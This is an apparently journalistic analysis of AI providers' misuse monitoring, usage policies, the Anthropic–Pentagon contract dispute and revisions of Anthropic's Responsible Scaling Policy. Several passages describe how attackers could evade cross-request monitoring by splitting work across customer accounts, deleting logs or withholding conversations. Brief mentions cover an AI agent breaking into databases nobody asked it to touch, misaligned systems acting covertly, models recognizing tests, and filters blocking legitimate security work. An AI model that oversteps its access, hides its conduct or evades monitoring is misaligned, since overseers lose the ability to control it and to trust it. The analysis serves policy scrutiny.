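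OpenAI's Private Retention may leave an even less complete record. According to the API documentation, OpenAI may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" from one interface for automated review, and the same policy applies to its main interface. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten at random and the older checks flagged nothing, it would keep on average one request from a ten-step attack. It needs at least two to see any pattern, and it would have only a 26% chance of keeping that many. The documentation gives no sampling rate, so OpenAI may sample far more than one in ten.

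The investigators also need examples of the attack to write a good rule. They can't read any from customers on these systems unless a customer shares them, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train its classifiers. They would have to learn about the method from consumer accounts and from businesses with ordinary storage. This will often work, since attackers tend to try the same methods in several places. But a method used only through customers with private storage could go unnoticed for a long time, because the software that scans their data has no rule for detecting it and investigators can't read the data to write one.

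### Attackers who use several customers' accounts

The thief might have stolen keys from six customers and sent a few requests through each. Both companies cite misuse spread across accounts as a reason for the new monitoring, but neither says in its announcement whether the system can link different customers' accounts.

It probably can't do this easily. An insurer and a hospital each keep their logs in separate storage under separate encryption keys, and neither would want a program to copy the text of its conversations to the other for comparison. OpenAI would at least receive six signals in the category "cyber", but it couldn't use them to tell one thief with six stolen API keys from six security teams that were unusually busy that week.

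Anthropic's arrangement has a further gap, because different companies run the monitoring. Someone with separate keys for Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud would be sending requests through three separately operated systems. The operators could share warnings, perhaps as scrambled fingerprints that match when two requests are alike, but the announcement does not describe this. Fingerprints would reveal a little about what customers are asking, so customers would have to agree to their use.

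Pogorelec cites an operation that targeted roughly 50 organizations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. EFS might catch such an operation if all the agents worked under one customer's account. If the operator split them among several customers' accounts, each customer's monitoring might pick up only a few ordinary-looking tasks.

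### When the customer is the attacker, or does nothing

EFS works best when the customer is a victim. An insurer whose key has been stolen wants to know, and its staff can best tell which requests were theirs. The same is true if an employee is misusing the model, or if an AI agent has started breaking into internal databases that nobody asked it to touch.

If the customer is the attacker, it only learns from the alert that its method has been noticed. Anthropic has some protection against this, because it chooses who is eligible and the older checks on single requests still run. But the system may become harder to police as it spreads. Anthropic says it is working to support products that other companies build on Claude for eligible customers, and those companies may know little about what their users are doing. The covert virology platform that Anthropic found in May reached Claude through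 partners with ZDR.

OpenAI is better placed here because it gets its own signal and can cut off the account. It would still have trouble judging an appeal, because the customer holds the conversations and decides which ones to share. A dishonest customer could send ten innocent ones and leave out the two that matter. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it would check that the record is complete. A tamper-proof index of the stored conversations would let OpenAI see that two were missing without reading any of them.

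An honest customer might ignore the alert. Help Net Security observes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a small security team may already have more alerts than it can read. Gogia similarly says that OpenAI's version moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than eliminating it.

The customer has less incentive to do this work when someone else suffers the harm. In the example, the thief uses the insurer's key to attack a hospital. The insurer loses some money on its API bill, while the hospital may lose its patients' records. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for reading a Safety Case and no penalty for leaving it unread. OpenAI can act on a serious signal if the customer doesn't, but neither its announcement nor its API documentation specifies how long it would wait.

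Customers also control the storage, so they could delete the logs early or withdraw the software's permission to read them. An intruder who has broken into the customer's cloud account might be able to do the same to avoid detection. The provider could respond by refusing further requests, and it would be sensible to write this into the contract, but the public announcements don't mention it.

### What the wording of the promise allowed

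OpenAI's ZDR promise limits only what OpenAI itself retains. Customers could always keep their own copies, and PSP depends on that. OpenAI could therefore add detection across requests without breaking its promise. EFS lets Anthropic make a similar promise again for the models on which it had stopped offering ZDR.

If the contracts had instead promised that no copy of a prompt would exist anywhere an hour after the answer, neither system would have been possible without changing them. As Gogia puts it, a system can't detect behavior over time unless it remembers something, and this promise would have ruled out remembering anything useful. The actual contracts restricted who could hold or see the data, which left the engineers room to look for a solution.

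The customer does give up some advantages of the stricter promise. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. The new systems do keep logs, which a court might order the customer to produce and thieves could steal. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could reach logs on a customer's servers. A hospital that has told patients nobody stores their questions would have to change what it tells them.

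EFS also suits large customers better than small ones. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy. Help Net Security rightly calls this a self-selected group of large buyers. These banks already have cloud storage, their own encryption keys and full-time staff to investigate alerts. A six-person medical software company may have none of these, and could find it easier to let the provider keep the data or to use an older model.

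The promise left room for a response, but even for the large customers that response wasn't quick. More than five months passed between the 30-day rule in June and the public beta in November. OpenAI still offers ZDR to approved customers on GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Its API documentation lists ZDR with and without PSP as separate arrangements, and its description of PSP doesn't specify which models require it. A customer using Astra under plain ZDR would be subject only to the checks on single requests.

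## Usage policies: rules changed after new misuse, and contracts that fix permitted uses

Customers read a usage policy to learn what they may do with a model, and the public can read it to learn what the provider refuses to support. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids using Claude for predictive policing (using data to guess where crimes will happen or who will commit them). Companies that sell such software to police departments therefore need a different supplier, and residents of a city whose police buy it know that Claude shouldn't be part of it.

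The company wants protection in case Anthropic forbids something the company already sells, while the residents worry that Anthropic will permit something it now forbids. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates the policy, but the residents aren't customers, so they would have to keep checking the website.

### Who can change the rules, and how fast

Anthropic states near the top of the policy that it will update the rules as risks evolve or "as we learn about unanticipated risks". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) contained almost the same sentence, so customers who signed up then also had warning that the rules would change.

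Anthropic's usage policy sets no notice period for changes. Anthropic announced changes on 15 August 2025 that took effect on 15 September. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had captured it by 21 October, so customers had at least three weeks' notice.

Anthropic can stop an attack without waiting for the notice period to end. It can limit or close an account as soon as it suspects a violation, and its real-time filters can block requests whether or not a written rule forbids them. If investigators discover a new attack method, engineers can change the filters the same week and lawyers can revise the policy later. The notice period therefore gives honest customers time to adjust without giving attackers much extra time.

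The rules can change even under a negotiated contract. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prevail over a customer's own agreement if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain a similar clause. In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI also reserves the right to update its services, and agrees to notify a customer if an update materially reduces what they can do.

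If a company signs a three-year contract that refers to the provider's usage policy, the natural reading is that it must follow whatever version is in force at the time. To keep the rules fixed, the company would have to attach a dated copy and get the provider to agree that neither later versions nor the standard terms override it. Anthropic's policy mentions tailored restrictions only for "certain governmental customers", and only if Anthropic judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Some large businesses may have privately obtained similar terms.

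### Cyber rules, and the people who break into computers for a living

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. By August 2025 Anthropic was selling its own agents, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that they brought new risks of malware, cyberattacks and large-scale abuse. The update added a section on breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic reported several attacks of this kind that year, including the espionage campaign it later cited for the 30-day rule.

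The current version of the policy forbids looking for flaws in a system without its owner's authorization, writing ransomware, and building automated tools to compromise many systems at once. These bans changed very little for criminals, who were already breaking the law.

The rules are more useful before a crime has happened. Someone might use Claude to build a tool that could break into thousands of office networks, but not have run it yet. Whether that is illegal could depend on the country and the person's intent. Anthropic can close the account under its usage policy without settling either point.

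But security professionals do many of the same things. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The policy therefore exempts lawful research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or operates, or whose owner has authorized the work. It also exempts work within bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

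Anthropic can't verify permission from a prompt, because an attacker can claim the owner's authorization as easily as a tester can. Its filters therefore block more than its policy forbids. Anthropic explained in its Transparency Hub in July 2026 that the filters restrict both ransomware development, which has little or no defensive use, and vulnerability discovery, which defenders do routinely. The policy now states that a blocked request is not by itself evidence of a violation.

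Security testers whose requests are repeatedly blocked can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users adjusted safeguards on some models. Biologists have a similar program. Verification lets Anthropic respond to a new attack by tightening a filter for nearly everyone while approved testers keep working. A general ban would stop the testers too, and attackers could then be the first to find the flaws in their clients' systems.

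Anthropic sets the program's eligibility criteria, which a student or a one-person firm may have trouble meeting. Anyone who steals a verified tester's API key might also get its looser safeguards, which would make those accounts more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones. Anthropic writes only that it "may offer" such programs, so applicants have no right to approval.

### What a customer can claim after a change

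In August 2025, Anthropic clarified that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, including employment, applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. A company selling software that used Claude to rank job applicants for employers could reasonably conclude that it was exempt.

The November 2026 policy lists ranking candidates as a high-risk use and applies the requirements to anyone who does it. A qualified person must review the recommendation before an employer acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI was involved. Reviewing 10,000 applicants a month at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about five full-time employees. The rule may well be good for applicants, but it could ruin the company's business model.

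The company probably can't claim much, because it agreed to a policy that provided for future changes and had a few weeks' notice. Even a customer with a good claim may not recover much money. In November 2023, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, capped each side's liability in most cases at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and generally excluded lost profits. A customer paying $4,000 a month could normally have recovered no more than $48,000, even if it had built a product worth millions.

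A penetration tester is slightly better off because the written exception still covers the work, which helps if Anthropic accuses the tester of a violation. But the exception doesn't oblige Anthropic to let a particular request through the filter or to approve the tester for the verification program.

A customer that wants firmer protection has to bargain for it before signing, and most customers have little to bargain with.

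### The Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department also had its own usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

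The two remaining prohibitions covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. They existed only as contract terms. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

In fall 2025 the two sides began negotiating a new deployment. The department wanted to replace all the restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

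On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, which would contradict the label by treating Claude as essential.

Laws already restrict surveillance and the use of weapons, and the government holds that Congress and elected officials should decide what else to forbid. A military also needs to know that its software will work during an operation. The department can make both arguments without wanting to spy on Americans. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America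 First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly points to the operational uncertainty when a vendor that the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. The department was free to choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

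Both sides had a point. The department worried about losing a tool in the middle of a war, and Anthropic worried about uses that might be lawful only because no legislature had considered them yet.

They also disagreed about an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. Anthropic may have offered this as flexibility, but an exception that only the company can grant works much like a veto. To the department, it meant that an officer in the middle of an operation would depend on a company executive answering the phone, and Michael called it an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

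Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company.

Anthropic later gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It had kept the two limits even though doing so was very expensive, which is good evidence that they were credible. The refusal may also have won it some customers and employees, so the net cost is hard to estimate.

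### Two laws and two courts

The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The California court issued a preliminary injunction against that designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied the statute. The judge noted that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal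 designation, saying that the two sides were "very close".

The judge accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company from punishment for insisting on a limit, but doesn't require the government to buy on those terms.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the department's action under it, two to one. The majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and held that the person's motives don't matter, so Anthropic could be a risk even if its intentions were noble. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

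The majority also answered the argument that Anthropic can't change a deployed model. It said that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a problem for anyone who negotiates fixed terms with an AI company. A contract can fix the permitted uses for ten years, but the customer will want a newer model long before then, and the supplier decides how that model behaves. The California court thought the department had some protection because it tests each new model before approving it, but testing may miss a refusal that nobody thought to test for.

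Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute required deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

If she is right, a limit in a defense contract lasts only until the government objects strongly enough. Even if the contract requires both parties to agree to any change, the government could threaten to shut the contractor out of a large market. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

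Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, although the California court has set aside the other one.

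### OpenAI's contract and the law on the day of signing

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

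Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that some commentators suspected Hegseth would not have given OpenAI what he had just denied Anthropic, and that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or even ineffective. OpenAI's answer is partly that the Department of War can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems and can update its classifiers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that OpenAI personnel will be "in the loop".

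A promise to use AI lawfully could come to allow much more than it did at signing, because the government that signed the contract can rewrite its own policies and Congress can rewrite statutes. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the department must keep to those standards even if the rules later change. The blogger drew337494 quotes this explanation in *Perfectly Transparent* and is unsure about it.

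Assuming the clause works as OpenAI describes, it deals with some later events better than others.

| Later event | "All lawful uses" alone | Also tied to the law at signing | Named ban on mass domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress permits mass surveillance that was illegal at signing | Allowed | Still forbidden | Still forbidden |
| The department loosens its own weapons policy | Allowed if still lawful | Old policy still applies | No effect |
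| Congress forbids a use that was legal at signing | Forbidden | Forbidden, since use must also be lawful | Forbidden, since the new law applies anyway |
| A new model makes possible mass surveillance that no law covers | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Tying permitted uses to the law as it stood at signing protects against a government that later loosens the rules. It doesn't help with Amodei's objection, because any gap in the law at signing stays in the contract. Suppose that in February 2026 no law prevents an agency from combining thousands of harmless public records into a profile of every adult in a city, because no agency has had the staff to do it. If a later model can do it overnight, the old law still won't forbid it.

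OpenAI's separate ban might cover that case, and the company soon strengthened the wording. On 2 March, three days after the deal, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would amend it. Under the new language, quoted in an AFP report carried by Space War, the department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. According to The Intercept (2026), Altman also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services.

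The word "intentionally" leaves out one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It protects an analyst who comes across an American's name while studying a foreign network, but it also means that someone would have to prove what the department intended, and outsiders would rarely see the evidence.

The amendment shows that a signed contract can change within days if both sides want it to. OpenAI can also update its classifiers without renegotiating the contract, which gives it more practical control over the department's use of its models than Anthropic had over the department's use of Claude.

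The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also create a problem for OpenAI, because a company that can update filters on a live system could deny the department a function more easily than one that hands over a finished model. The majority stressed that Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential. OpenAI accepted that term, so it may be safe for now. But on the majority's reading of the statute, good intentions wouldn't protect OpenAI if its relationship with the department soured. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation.

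### Broad wording and specific wording

Anthropic originally banned all lobbying and campaign content because it didn't know how AI-generated material would affect elections. The broad ban covered misuses that nobody had invented yet, but it also got in the way of policy research and civic education. In August 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. A teacher could now ask for help with a lesson on campaign speeches, but Anthropic accepted the risk that someone would find a harmful use the new rules didn't cover.

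When a provider knows little about a threat, it makes sense to start with a broad ban and narrow it as the provider learns which uses are harmless. Until then, the ban also restricts honest users, and Anthropic has received feedback from them about this.

Specific rules are easier for businesses to plan around, but they leave gaps. Anthropic's cyber policy permits testing on systems the user owns or operates. A criminal could install common office software on a laptop, look for flaws there without breaking that rule, and later attack other people's copies. A broader rule against any search for flaws would close this gap but would also stop a lot of useful defensive work. Anthropic relies on filters and verification because neither wording is good enough by itself.

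The defense contracts have the same problem. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA is specific enough that an auditor could, in principle, check it by looking at who has accounts. But another office in the department could analyze the same data. A ban on "mass surveillance" would cover that office too, but people could disagree about how many Americans must be monitored before the surveillance counts as "mass."

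When the wording is broad, someone has to decide doubtful cases after everyone has signed. Under its ordinary usage policy, Anthropic decides, and can suspend an account on suspicion while it does. Under a clause permitting "all lawful uses", the department's lawyers would normally decide first, and the supplier may never hear about the case.

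## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed safety levels to revisable plans

Anthropic itself decides doubtful cases under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because no customer or government signed it. The company adopted the policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. It has since published eight more versions, the latest in July 2026.

In early versions of the policy, Anthropic paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards. A capability threshold was a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous in a particular way, for example by helping people make biological weapons. An AI Safety Level (ASL) was a numbered set of safeguards against misuse and theft, with stricter ones at higher numbers. A model that crossed the biological weapons threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards.

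If testers had found that a new model crossed that threshold while the filters against dangerous requests were still half finished, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until the filters worked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

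Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined. It expected some of the safeguards to be too hard for one company, and hoped governments would have seen the danger by then and would help.

There was also an escape clause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the later rewrite. He says the RSP always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. (He is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a personal stake in the company.)

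METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the idea, had suggested a demanding version of such a clause. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, which would discourage them from using the clause lightly.

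Anthropic could also change the policy through its amendment procedure, which required no such admission, and it eventually used that procedure to drop the duty to pause.

### What the fixed levels achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025, having developed filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet the standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's original announcement.

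Karnofsky believes Anthropic's filters would be weaker without something very much like the RSP. The work involved many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to run the classifiers efficiently on live traffic, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and cloud partners had to run the same checks. A public requirement gave everyone a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky was arguing to replace the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. He isn't sure the filters were worth all the effort.

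Karnofsky is less happy with the effect on security. ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and particularly on limiting how fast data could leave its network, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

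Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Version 2.2 settled this by no longer requiring protection against any sophisticated insiders under the standard. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3.

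Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion were sensible. The biological threat it had in mind required many people to get hold of an unguarded model, and a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to lead to that than a theft by one of a few employees. But when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it did so because of its reasoning or because of the deadline.

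The fixed rules had already caused smaller problems. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

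A longer interval may well have produced better tests, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself. But it responded to missing its own requirements by loosening them.

### Thresholds that tests could not settle

The policy assumed testers could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Those tests didn't show the risk was high either, because answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

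Automated AI research raised the same difficulty. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers models that could fully automate entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 because applying the filters to a model that turned out not to need them would only lose it some money and annoy some customers. Applying the next level as a precaution would have been far more disruptive. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. RAND, a research organization, describes the highest level on its published security scale as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way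 to reach the necessary security in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting access so severely that the effect would be similar.

The people assessing risk knew that declaring a model over the threshold could do enormous damage to the company, and Karnofsky felt strong pressure to find that models were below it or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. Still, the company that would be harmed by a pause also had to judge whether the condition for one had been met.

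### What version 3.0 kept and what it gave up

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum over military uses, but Karnofsky had already been pushing for the change for a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

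The table summarizes both columns as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). None of the thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
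| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's second-highest level |
| Commit serious sabotage, because people rely on them and give them wide access | Report on the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that they won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
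| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and search the logs with AI, test alignment and filters, publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and AI systems with dangerous goals |

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations is widest for automated research. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't promise how safe the result will be.

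Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". A developer should now make a strong argument that its models are safe, in whatever way suits the threat. This leaves room for attacks and defenses nobody has thought of yet, but it also gives a developer more freedom to accept its own weak argument. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

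The new policy requires Anthropic to publish two kinds of document. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Missing a goal doesn't delay a model. Anthropic promises only to grade itself in public and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it couldn't meet it.

Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to provide enough pressure. He compares the Roadmap to a runner trying to beat their own best time, which he thinks makes people run faster than trying for a world record.

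There is some evidence for this. Anthropic had aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty program at finding ways past its chemical and biological filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The company had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and its earlier goal on data retention led to no further public goal.

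Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One is that such systems are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

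These reports partly replace the old escape clause. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating high risk, and wants to proceed largely because its own contribution is small, it must say in the report how it compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must approve that report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether to approve other reports.

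The Trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it needn't give advance notice. The board could therefore consult the Trust, ignore its advice, and remove the requirement for the Trust's approval. Germany's Article 79 has the same weakness, on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading.

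### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 in April (twice), May and July. Some of the changes gave it more freedom and others gave outsiders more power.

| Subject | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or automation plausibly helps double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely |
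| Threshold for new biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to threat actors; potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Replaces scarce experts; potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Internal criticism of Risk Reports | Separate reviewers give feedback | Anthropic seeks feedback internally |
| Who sees the full report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
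| Date of the information | Covers models public at publication | May stop up to 30 days before publication |
| Redactions | No duty to disclose each one | Anthropic must disclose that each one exists |
| Outside reviewers | Anthropic consults the Trust on whom to choose | The Trust must approve them and can also request a review |

Anthropic logged nearly all of these changes and gave reasons for most of them, which is better than the unannounced edits to its data retention terms. But it described the loss of separate internal reviewers in the log only as a change in "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports", so a reader would have to compare the two texts to learn what had changed. Zhu counted changes like this as vaguely disclosed.

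The April revision also clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. Anthropic already had this freedom, but it became relevant in November.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix to the policy keeps some duties to delay, but makes them depend on competitors. These duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

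| What Anthropic knows | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it is ahead, and that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
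| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor is three months behind. The competitor says its safeguards are good but publishes few details. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and it has no strong evidence that everyone else is careful, so the appendix doesn't require it to wait. The appendix also wouldn't require it to wait if the competitor were obviously reckless.

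Anthropic is probably unsure about its competitors most of the time. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company can't easily inspect its rivals' secret models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait when it was unsure of its own safeguards, whereas the appendix normally allows it to continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

Karnofsky agrees that the appendix does little. He says it mainly signals Anthropic's intentions, and that a stricter rule, such as pausing unless competitors were known to be careful, could force a very expensive delay that nobody thought was useful.

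### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Soon after the policy changed, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, a situation the old policy had been written for. The disclosure came on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with earlier ones. Two weeks before, Anthropic had written that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

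The determination depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, normal progress makes AI development nine times more effective in a year, through three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace doubles if that gain comes in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup. It doesn't count if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of improvement run out.

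Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes this doubling or expects it. It relied on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. Using forecasts lets it prepare earlier, since the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time the trend is visible. But outsiders can't test the forecasts, because Anthropic has withheld some of them.

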